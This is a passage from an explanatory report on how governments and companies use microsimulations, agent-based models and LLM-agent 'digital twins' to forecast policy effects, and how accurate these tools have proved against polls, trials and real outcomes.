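| UN Development Programme | Agent-based model of spending priorities | Recommends | In use by 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | AI for drafting and revising law | Recommends | Announcement, April 2025 |

### Taxes and benefits

The British Treasury published a microsimulation alongside the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026) covers measures such as a two-point rise in tax rates on property income, a £2 cap on bus fares and the removal of VAT from household electricity. For each tenth of the income distribution, the Treasury compares average incomes in 2027–28 with what they would be without any of these policies. In the simulation, the poorest households gain most as a share of their income, and only the richest 20% lose on average.

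The calculation leaves out business taxes, government borrowing and changes to regulation, including the minimum wage. It also excludes any effect of growth policies on jobs or pay. A Budget that only raised the minimum wage and corporation tax would appear to affect no household. The Treasury lists these exclusions on the first page of the analysis, but readers can easily forget them when looking at a bar chart that marks the "Overall" effect.

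Those charts describe decisions that ministers had already made. The Treasury also uses simulation earlier, when it advises policymakers on how a tax or welfare measure would affect households. Its main model for this is the Intra-Governmental Tax and Benefit Microsimulation (IGOTM), according to *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (HM Treasury, 2024).

Researchers outside government can run a similar analysis. *Policy impact assessment* (2026) examines the previous year's Budget with UKMOD, an academic model of British taxes and benefits. It simulates each year from 2026 to 2030 under both the old law and the new one, keeping every household's market income the same in both cases. This isolates the effect of the rules, but it leaves out people's responses to them, which in the earlier tax example turned a gain for the government into a loss.

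The European Commission's research centre maintains EUROMOD, which is related to UKMOD and covers every EU country. The Commission uses it to estimate who gains and loses from member states' reforms. Because EUROMOD stores all countries' rules in a common format, an analyst can also estimate what would happen if one country adopted another's child benefit.

Some departments want to add interaction between people to their models, as some central banks have done with agent-based models. UKRI (2023), Britain's public research funder, said in an advertisement for a research fellowship that the Department for Work and Pensions wanted help developing both microsimulation and agent-based modelling of the benefit system. An agent-based model could represent claimants who hear about a benefit from their neighbours. The advertisement is not evidence that the department has a working model.

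### PolicyEngine in Whitehall

PolicyEngine is a nonprofit whose free microsimulation software covers the US and the UK. Anyone can design a reform on its website and see the estimated effect on the budget, on poverty or on their own household. Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues (2026) describe the software in a peer-reviewed paper, *policyengine*. While drafting that paper in public, Vahid Ahmadi (2026), in *Add JOSS paper for submission*, reported a test that simulated raising the income people in Britain can earn tax-free from £12,570 to £15,000. The software estimated that income tax revenue would fall by about £21.8 billion, and a UK simulation took about seven seconds to run. The model does not include effects on the wider economy.

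Several sources report that the British government uses PolicyEngine, but the evidence cited for the Treasury doesn't show adoption. The Nuffield Foundation, in *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation*, describes the tools it has funded as "now used within government". Ahmadi's summary of the draft says that 10 Downing Street and HM Treasury have adopted PolicyEngine, citing the Treasury's own transparency record for the latter. In that record, dated December 2024, the Treasury classes the software as a pilot and states that it "does not currently use PolicyEngine". The Treasury may have started using it since then.

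The evidence for Downing Street is a little better. PolicyEngine says its co-founder Nikhil Woodruff spent six months there as an Innovation Fellow, adapting the model for government analysis. Downing Street has had a data science team since mid-2020, and according to UKRI's *Fellowship Opportunity Description* (2023), the team's job is to improve how data and evidence inform key decisions. These sources don't include an example of a tax or benefit decision that PolicyEngine influenced.

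The Treasury's pilot addressed weaknesses in the household survey its models rely on. The survey reaches too few rich people, and respondents under-report their benefits. PolicyEngine pools several years of the survey and copies every record. In the copies, it replaces people's incomes with predictions from a machine-learning model trained on tax records. It then adjusts how many real households each record represents until the totals match official statistics.

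The Treasury tested the result by comparing it with the output of its existing model. For National Insurance, a tax on earnings, almost 60% of the figures were within 0.5% of each other, which the Treasury called "very accurate", though the rest were further apart. The income tax figures agreed less well, which the Treasury thought was probably because it had trouble finding matching variables to compare. But agreement between the two models can't show which one is right. PolicyEngine is supposed to correct errors in the survey, so wherever it succeeds, it should disagree with a model that uses the uncorrected survey.

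PolicyEngine's strongest selling point for institutions that want to keep their grasp on the systems they govern is its open code. Ahmadi's draft argues that outsiders cannot independently verify proprietary models. In the discussion of the draft, a colleague found that a US example crashed at the final stage, probably because the code looked for a variable called "payroll_tax" while the US model supplied "employee_payroll_tax". The colleague warned that such mismatches would recur as the model's tax rules changed. Anyone can read that exchange and check the fix, but a ministry that adopted the software would still need staff who could do so. The skills the Treasury lists as required include Python, knowledge of the file structure and an understanding of how the software alters the survey.

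### Systems that recommend

Hitachi and Kyoto University have built a tool that does more than estimate the effects of a proposal. In the first exercise, published in 2017, researchers linked 149 social indicators in a causal model, and the software generated about 20,000 possible futures for Japan up to 2052. It sorted these into groups and looked for where they diverged. The most important divergence, eight to ten years ahead, was between continued concentration in the cities and a spread into the regions. The researchers judged the spread into the regions more sustainable and proposed policies to achieve it. Nagano Prefecture and other authorities have since used the method in their own long-term planning.

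In this method, people still choose which future they prefer, but the software calculates when they must act and which indicators matter most. Those recommendations depend on the causal links the researchers put in, so any mistake in those links affects all 20,000 futures.

The UN Development Programme has used an agent-based model to help developing countries work out which areas, such as health, education or transport, should come first in meeting their development goals. *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (Margetts, 2022) describes this model and a trial in which researchers fed police officers' daily activity data into a simulation so that managers could try out different staffing levels. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, wanted governments to do more of this. But she also quoted proponents of digital twins of whole societies, who warned that such twins were "a long way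 from being able to simulate real human systems".

The most ambitious government plan has so far only been announced. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write new laws and revise old ones. The system would connect the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. O'Reilly also wanted constant revision, but of agencies' regulations rather than the laws themselves. The system would have to extrapolate the effects of laws that nobody has tried.

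### An evacuation plan shaped by LLM agents

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a project with a university's emergency preparedness team that ran from May 2024 to August 2025. The team plans for storms, bomb threats and shootings. It had never routinely used simulation, and usually revised the previous year's plan through discussion. Five members took part, and they made no promise to act on the results.

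The first prototype used 100 agents to simulate students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The team considered misinformation an important problem but did not trust the simulation, because they had nothing to compare it with. Much of the conversation in a real emergency takes place in private channels that the university can't see. So the researchers and the team switched to the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch the crowd leave the stadium.

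A version with 500 agents followed in early April 2025. The officials immediately noticed missing details such as aisles, volunteer coordinators and people who need a ramp. They had not listed all of these in interviews, and some came to mind only when they saw a simulation that got them wrong. By late April the model had 3,000 agents and a recognisable stadium. One official noticed that the crowd became congested well before it reached the exits, as students heading for distant exits ran into each other. The team used recordings of this version to train volunteers for the ceremony in May.

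When the researchers watched that ceremony, they found that more than half of the people there were relatives and friends. Many students went to look for their families afterwards, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats. The simulator's first practical use had been to train volunteers, with a simulation that contained students and coordinators but no families.

The researchers then built a version with nearly 13,000 agents, including families. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated each agent's intended destination and its messages to others, while ordinary code moved the agents through the stadium. In June the team found that a routine exit took about 20 minutes in the simulation, which matched their own experience. One official said this gave them "some baseline trust". Because of this match, they were willing to use the model for emergencies they had never seen.

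This is a reasonable start, but it is weak validation. The researchers redesigned the model after watching the May ceremony, so its resemblance to that ceremony comes partly from calibration. A calm exit also mainly tests the code that moves people through aisles and gates. It provides little evidence about whether the language model can predict what frightened people do, which matters most in an emergency. Li, Das and Shirado acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under a real threat.

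In August the team used the model to compare plans by how long 80% of the agents took to get out. Moving the coordinators, which had been one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23%, because it was near where students and families got in each other's way. The benefit held for severe weather and bomb threats, unless the bomb was near that exit. An official suggested another exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea after the researchers tested it and found that it did less well.

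The team adopted two of the three proposals from this work, both of which it could carry out on its own authority: training coordinators to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and writing separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The third proposal, the new exit, had the clearest numerical support, but any change to the building needs a formal feasibility review, which was still under way when the study ended. Police take command in a bomb threat or shooting, which limited how far the team could apply the new procedures.

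The simulator informed these decisions, and it helped that the officials understood the stadium well enough to catch the simulator's mistakes. They remained somewhat sceptical, and one said the system is "as good as the information that we provide". Nobody has shown that the changes make an evacuation safer. The researchers also did not compare their simulator with a conventional agent-based model, which might have found the same exit without a language model.

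The same group has since built a tool that lets officials change a simulation while it runs. Planners had earlier told the researchers that a simulation is no use in a meeting if the results take hours. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with five preparedness professionals, using a simulation of 12,278 people at a graduation ceremony. Users can move an exit, reword an announcement or ask an agent why it ran in a particular direction. The agents' answers helped the professionals notice gaps in their plans. But a language model can give a plausible reason for a choice no real person would make, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the simulated crowd is realistic.

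### Companies selling synthetic populations

Businesses have adopted LLM agents faster than governments have. Aaru, a start-up founded in March 2024, builds populations of agents, each with an age, an income, a postcode and other characteristics, and surveys them in place of people. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that Aaru uses data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Its co-founder Ned Koh argues that such data are more reliable than surveys because "people lie". To persuade sceptical customers, Aaru reruns a survey they have already carried out, without seeing the answers.

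The clients and partners of Aaru that Roytburg names are all in the private sector. They include McDonald's, Bayer, the film company A24 and the consultancies EY and Accenture. One drinks company launched a still tea after working with Aaru. In December 2025 investors valued Aaru at up to $1 billion, although its annual revenue was below $10 million. Its best-known demonstration is a simulation of a New York mayoral primary that it says came within 2,000 votes of the final count.

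Simile, a competitor founded by Stanford researchers who pioneered LLM agents, announced $100 million in funding in February 2026. Its customers include the pharmacy chain CVS Health.

Public bodies could end up relying on these products without buying them directly, since EY and Accenture also advise governments. A ministry would then find it hard to check the work, because Koh did not disclose how Aaru's system is built or how it reduces political bias. Aaru admits that it tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, and could not predict what they would do, despite their decades of public statements. Its method may work for the average behaviour of a large group, but many policies depend on the decisions of a few powerful people.

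### The case for wider use

Geoff Mulgan, who once ran the British prime minister's Strategy Unit, wants governments to publish the reasoning that simulators usually contain. In *Knowledge Twins* (2026), he observes that every law or spending programme rests on some model of what causes what, even if nobody has written it down. He proposes that each ministry maintain a "knowledge twin", a public account of what it believes its actions will cause. Government language models would help to combine formal models, research findings, current data and the practical knowledge of staff into this account.

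Mulgan cites economic policy as a precedent. Governments already publish economic data and forecasts, and independent bodies such as the Institute for Fiscal Studies scrutinise their assumptions. A ministry responsible for prisons or social care faces much less such scrutiny. Mulgan concedes that economics has serious blind spots despite its openness, and that the approach depends on reliable data, which Britain has recently lacked even for its labour market.

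A knowledge twin could improve institutions' grasp of social and economic systems in a way a better forecast would not, because outsiders could see which causal claims to challenge. But a ministry would have to admit publicly where it is guessing, which ministers have obvious reasons to avoid.

In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who led the data science team at 10 Downing Street, describes how policy is made without good evidence. She recalls seeing "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight, with pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. In her view, when policies fail, it is nearly always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, least of all the people who have to deliver them.

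Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. But data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and no one can attribute a change to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which outweighed a slight fall in the share of people who reoffended. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

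In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert cites decades of research on how labels affect people who have committed crimes, but says she can find no clean causal study showing that this word reduces reoffending. She argues that a good process would have weighed the research, admitted its limits and made a judgement in the open.

The probation reform is a weak argument for more simulation, because the ministry already had a forecast and it was badly wrong. A simulation of the contracts might have revealed that payments would depend on data that arrived too late, but so would a pilot or a conversation with probation staff. Mulgan's proposal would have required the ministry to publish its claim that payment by results would cut reoffending. But the ministry went ahead despite objections from probation staff at the time, so publishing such claims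 will help only if someone can make the ministry answer the objections.

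## How accurate are the simulators?

Simulators have the best record with programmes that already exist, where researchers can check the estimates against randomised trials. LLM agents reproduce familiar opinions fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how a particular person will answer an unfamiliar question, and they often misjudge how far an intervention will change people's minds. The accuracy of all these methods is unknown for policies that nobody has tried.

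### Why a policy forecast is hard to check

A ministry can't directly check a forecast of a reform's effect, because it never sees what would have happened under the alternative. Comparing the simulator's output with recorded outcomes can also mislead. For example, the employment agency's training course raises everyone's chance of finding work by 6 points. A perfect simulator would forecast that 45% of the people who skipped the course would have found work if they had taken it. The agency's records show that 60% of the people who did take it found work. An analyst who compared the two figures would conclude that the simulator was off by 15 points, but the whole gap comes from who signed up. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats checking a simulator against real-world data as a problem of causal inference, which is the same problem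 the simulator has to solve.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a lottery decides who gets a place on the course, the winners and losers are alike on average in every way, including motivation. The difference in their later earnings is then the effect of the course plus random noise. But trials are expensive, and they are impossible for some policies, such as setting a national interest rate.

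Researchers therefore test what they can, and "accurate" ends up with several meanings. Suppose a ministry is thinking of ending a heating subsidy.

| What the simulator predicts | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A survey answer | 55% of people oppose ending the subsidy | An opinion poll |
| An individual's choice | A certain family will turn its heating down | What that family does |
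| An average treatment effect | Losing the subsidy cuts a household's gas use by 8% | A randomised trial |
| The outcome of a new policy | Ending the subsidy nationally puts 90,000 more families in arrears | Nothing beforehand, and only half the comparison afterwards |

Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the next. A language model could get the 55% right because it has learned that subsidies are popular, and still be useless for predicting gas use. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested this with large randomised experiments on climate-related interventions in several countries. The resemblance between simulated and real answers only weakly predicted how well the simulation estimated the interventions' effects.

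### Job training, checked against 37 trials

The strongest result for any of these methods comes from *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026), which revisits whether statistical estimates of the effects of job training match the results of randomised trials. Economists who compared the two from the 1980s onwards often found that they disagreed, but those economists had little data. One widely cited comparison group came from a survey of 15,992 adults. Chetty and colleagues linked records of 105,216 trainees to anonymised tax records for all American adults from 1999 to 2025, some 327 million people.

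The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict later earnings from work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood, using data on people who had not enrolled in the programme. They then used it to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme, and compared this with the trainee's actual earnings. A second model estimated how likely each person was to enrol. The researchers used it to correct the first model's errors, giving more weight to non-participants who closely resembled trainees. They call the result a "digital twin", but it is only a predicted income and involves no language model or simulated person.

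Tax records don't include people's motivation, so the estimates may still be biased. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the bias by comparing their estimates with the results of 37 trials from 2000 to 2019, covering 24 programmes. The spread of the differences shows how far to trust the method where there is no trial. If past estimates had been $300 too high on average, and had typically varied by $500 around that, an estimate of $2,000 for an untested programme would become $1,700, give or take about $1,000.

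The researchers measure accuracy by root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. By this measure, their estimates were about as accurate as the trials themselves, which also miss the true effect somewhat by chance. The estimates' error was 60% lower than that of the simpler statistical models in earlier research.

This is useful because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the US have had a randomised trial. The researchers applied the method to other places and years and found that the effect of the same programme varied a lot between locations. The programmes with the largest earnings gains placed more people in jobs in the industry they had trained for.

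A ministry could make only limited use of this method. All the programmes already had participants, so the method can't evaluate one that hasn't enrolled anyone. The error rate from the 37 trials applies to other programmes only if they resemble the ones chosen for trials. Training two million people in one year might also affect other people's wages, which training 105,000 over many years hardly does. Chetty also leads Opportunity Capital, which builds on these methods to invest in training programmes, and so has a stake in their success.

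### Opinion polls

Polls are the easiest check on LLM agents, since researchers can put the same question to real people. The Pew Research Center ran this check in 2026 on digital twins of survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A ministry that used them to find out who objects to a reform might conclude that a divided group was united.

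Simulators predict answers to familiar questions much more accurately than answers to new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. One would expect this pattern if the language model had learned the answers from years of published polls. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because all the agents share one model and its mistakes. Verasight, which published the report, is a polling firm and stands to lose business if synthetic respondents become popular.

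A simulator can also look accurate because the task is easy. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop, so a public body could use it without sending data to an AI company. The paper measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated results to match the real ones. On new questions from survey families the model had already seen, its error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national figure. Most of the accuracy was available without simulating anybody. On a separate set of new questions, the specialised model's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that had seen a few examples.

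Gallup, the polling company, has been testing agents from the start-up Simile, which builds them from in-depth interviews. About 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave these interviews, starting in autumn 2025. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say that the simulated answers were close enough to the real ones "to warrant continued exploration", particularly on topics that the interviews had covered, but they give no figures. They still want to know how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the agents' information goes out of date. Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates.

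Matching a poll isn't always the right goal, because people don't always do what they tell pollsters. Roytburg describes a wealth survey by the consultancy EY in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%, and says Aaru's simulation gave about 40%. If those numbers are right, the simulation was more accurate than the survey, but a bank that relied on the simulation would still expect to keep far too many clients.

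Aaru's forecast of the New York primary is also about behaviour. An election is a fair test if the company publishes its forecast beforehand, but a single success is weak evidence. Aaru says it missed by 2,000 votes, which would be 0.2 percentage points in a primary with a million voters. A forecaster whose errors are typically 3 points in either direction would come that close about one time in 20 by luck, and start-ups advertise the races they got right. A series of forecasts published in advance, including the misses, would be much more convincing. But even a long run of success at predicting votes would not show that the same agents can predict what a rent freeze does to the supply of flats.

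### Particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues made the best-known attempt to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The language model then received what one person had said and had to answer survey questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues have since rerun their analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

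People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect copy of someone would not score 100%. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Normalised accuracy accounts for this by dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The original version of the study became known for a score of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a normalised figure, not the share of answers the agents got right.

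The table shows the newer results, with each raw score also divided by 79.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent that knows only demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

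A method that treats everyone as identical, by predicting the most common answer, already scores 75%, so a normalised score of 87% is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency an agent closes. An agent given the interview closes half of the gap, and one given both the interview and the survey closes two thirds. A conventional machine-learning model without a language model reached 72.6% using participants' demographics and their other survey answers, although it also needed to learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting.

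The economic games are closer to what a finance ministry wants to know, but the interviews did not help the agents predict how people would play them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the group average for everyone. The agents' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. The sample also included few of the people most affected by benefit policy. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it.

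Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used GPT-4.1 to build digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then put the same new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies, on topics from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm. The studies had 1,784 human participants and 164 outcomes registered in advance.

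This study measures accuracy by how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 83%. On average, the twins scored 74.8%. Agents given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, agents given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The hundreds of extra questions therefore improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

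The digital twins did help somewhat with ranking people, for example by who is more likely to share an article. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. That is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

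Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- The twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They fall back on stereotypes. A twin's answers were closer to those of an agent with only demographic facts than to those of the real person.
- They represent some groups better than others, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
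- They have ideological leanings. Compared with their human counterparts, they trusted other people more, accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare.
- They are too rational and know too much. On questions with correct answers, they tended to get everything right.

A health ministry that used these twins to find out whether voters would accept a tax rise would get an overly optimistic answer.

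The twins also behaved differently when an experiment was famous. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic version. Any test that uses well-known experiments may therefore overstate how well the agents would perform in new ones.

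The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), published in *Science News* that September, almost certainly covers the same study, so it should not count as a second finding. Its date and subject match those of the journal's press release, which Scimex reproduces in *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

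Park and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, and have since repeated some of Peng's checks. Their best agents agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic agent only 64%, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic agent than to the real person. Newer models may explain part of this, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. The choice of questions is a likelier explanation. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions but still asked about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and surveys had also covered, while Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the participants had never discussed.

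A third study, from MIT and other institutions, tested this more directly. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers interviewed 54 people and tested how well various language models could predict their views. The best score was 77.6% for what people currently believed and 68.6% for how they would respond to a new hypothetical situation. The participants' own consistency was 85.7%. Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions about the new situations. On healthcare questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person would change their mind only 49% of the time, although when it correctly predicted a change, it usually got the direction right. Policy simulators have to make this kind of prediction because a new policy changes people's situations.

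### The effects of interventions

A ministry mostly wants to know average effects, so it can tolerate errors about individuals if they cancel out. The evidence for language models is more encouraging on average effects. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, a 2026 study in *Nature* suggests that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

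In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best agents also ranked the experiments by effect size in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large, and 8.2 times too large for agents with only demographic information. This is partly because simulated people's answers vary too little, and an effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers. A tax authority that used such agents to choose between reminder letters might pick the best letter and still badly overestimate the extra revenue. Five experiments are also too few to show how often even the ranking would be right.

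Simulators can also understate effects, so dividing every simulated effect by five would not fix the problem. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found that an intervention shifted beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations in people but only 0.065 in a simulation with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The same study identifies a flaw in how researchers often validate simulations, which is to accept a simulated effect if it falls within a set margin of the effect in people. When the human effect is close to zero, a simulator that always predicts no effect will also pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on three measures of people's intentions, but a constant prediction of zero would have passed on all three. Shao and colleagues added this comparison with zero after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a caution about the validation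 method than as an assessment of the model.

Calibration can reduce the errors where there are data to calibrate against. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) simulates how a population responds to policy interventions. Calibration reduced the error on the paper's measure from 78.3, with the language model's raw probabilities, to 25.8. Using ten personas instead of one made much less difference, since the calibrated error with one persona was 32.2. Most of the accuracy came from fitting the output to recorded behaviour, and a ministry has no such record for a policy it has not yet introduced.

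### Laws, companies and lobbies

The effect of a law also depends on how companies, agencies and foreign governments respond. Researchers have often simulated such organisations with LLM agents and judged the results by whether they seemed plausible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of this general kind, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

Their benchmark compares simulations with what happened. It contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents on AI, and the main tests are based on cases that human annotators coded from public evidence. A simulator has to predict whether a proposal will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them.

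Le and colleagues score the first task by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on proposals that passed and on those that failed. A language model given only the text of a proposal scored 0.80, below the 0.86 scored by a rule that looked only at the jurisdiction. The model reached 0.89 when it also received the events leading up to the proposal. A version with multiple agents scored 0.96, but the researchers discount that result because information about the outcome may have leaked into the forecast (contamination).

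Forecasts of help or harm were graded with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Without extra training, one language model that considered all the affected parties together scored 0.77. Giving each party its own agent, which is the main idea behind a society of LLM agents, lowered the score to 0.65, and letting the agents exchange messages for three rounds raised it only to 0.70.

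The researchers argue that separate agents are still useful because they show who might form alliances and why. But the alliances depend heavily on the prompt. None of the 77 simulated coalitions crossed the divide between the US and China at first. After the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

The benchmark also scores only the direction of an effect. An official who learns that a rule will harm small firms still doesn't know whether it will cost them £50 a year or put them out of business. Fair test cases are hard to find, because a bill must be too recent for the model to have read about its fate, yet old enough to have failed. Le and colleagues found only three such bills. They have stored 68 dated forecasts about pending bills, which they can score after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

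### Whole economies

Forecasts for a whole economy are easier to score, because new GDP figures arrive every quarter. The usual benchmark is a very simple AR(1) model, which predicts the next value of a series from its latest value and its long-run average. If growth averages 0.4% a quarter, the latest figure is 1.4%, and the model assumes that 30% of any deviation from the average persists each quarter, it forecasts 0.7% for the next quarter and 0.49% for the one after. Within a year, its forecasts are close to the average.

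According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026), central banks mainly rely on DSGE models, which are no more accurate than simple benchmarks when forecasting more than one quarter ahead. These macroeconomic models derive behaviour from what households and firms want. The OECD's growth forecasts typically miss by about 1.5 percentage points.

For decades, agent-based models could not compete in forecasting. The paper describes a 2023 model of the Austrian economy, by Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch, as a watershed. The model's GDP forecasts were competitive with those of the IMF, the OECD and Austrian forecasters. Central bank researchers have taken an interest. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), co-written by a Bank of England researcher, presents fast, open software based on this model. It reports that the original model's short-term forecasts are competitive with those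 of DSGE models and of vector autoregressions, which predict several series together from their past values.

"Competitive" means about as good, and results from other countries suggest that the margins are small. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) compares Poledna's model with an AR(1) at six horizons. For inflation, the typical error of Poledna's model was 2% larger than the AR(1)'s at the shortest horizon, the same at the next two, and between 2% and 4% smaller at the three longest. The paper's own calibrated model had lower errors than both Poledna's model and the AR(1) on every measure in 33 of 38 countries.

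Agent-based models therefore belong beside the standard ones as forecasting tools. But a good GDP forecast is weak evidence that a model gets the effect of a policy right. Suppose two models both forecast growth of 1.5% with taxes unchanged, but one implies that a tax cut would add a full point and the other that it would add nothing. If the government leaves taxes alone and growth is 1.5%, both forecasts are correct. If the government cuts taxes, the result still may not show which model is right, because an ordinary forecasting error of 1.5 points is larger than the one-point effect in dispute.

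### When is a forecast accurate enough?

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a training programme costs $6,000 per person and a model estimates that it raises lifetime earnings by $15,000, give or take $5,000. The programme is worth funding anywhere in that range. If the estimate were $7,000 with the same margin, the government would be better off running a trial. By this standard, Chetty and colleagues' method is already accurate enough for many decisions about existing training programmes, and it is one of the few methods with a measured margin of error.

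LLM agents are good enough for jobs in which a mistake does little harm and somebody will catch it. A department with 20 draft letters and the budget to test three could reasonably use agents to pick the three, because the trial will expose a bad choice. The agents are not yet reliable enough for a government to use them to predict how large an effect will be, or how it will differ between groups. Park and colleagues themselves say such uses need separate validation.

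None of these studies tests the tax and benefit microsimulations that governments use most. The part of a forecast that assumes nobody changes their behaviour should be about as reliable as the household records behind it. The rest depends on assumptions about how people respond, such as the elasticity of taxable income. The more a reform differs from earlier ones, the less reliable these assumptions are.

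The evidence indicates that simulators are less accurate for policies unlike any in their data. LLM agents did worse on new poll questions than on familiar ones, and worse on hypothetical situations than on current beliefs. A universal basic income or a ration on flights would differ much more from what the models had seen than those questions did. Nobody has measured how much accuracy falls for policies that unfamiliar, so forecasts for them have no known margin of error. Trying the policy in one region first would supply some of the missing data, although people may behave differently when they know that the trial is temporary.

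## Does a forecast stay true once people act on it?

A forecast can stay true once people act on it, but only if the forecaster has correctly allowed for their reaction, including how many of them will believe the forecast. A new policy can also change the behaviour that a simulator learned from older data, so its forecast may fail even if the public never sees it.

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Some are self-fulfilling. If savers hear that a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Others are self-defeating, such as a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers until the road is full.

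### Can a public forecast come true?

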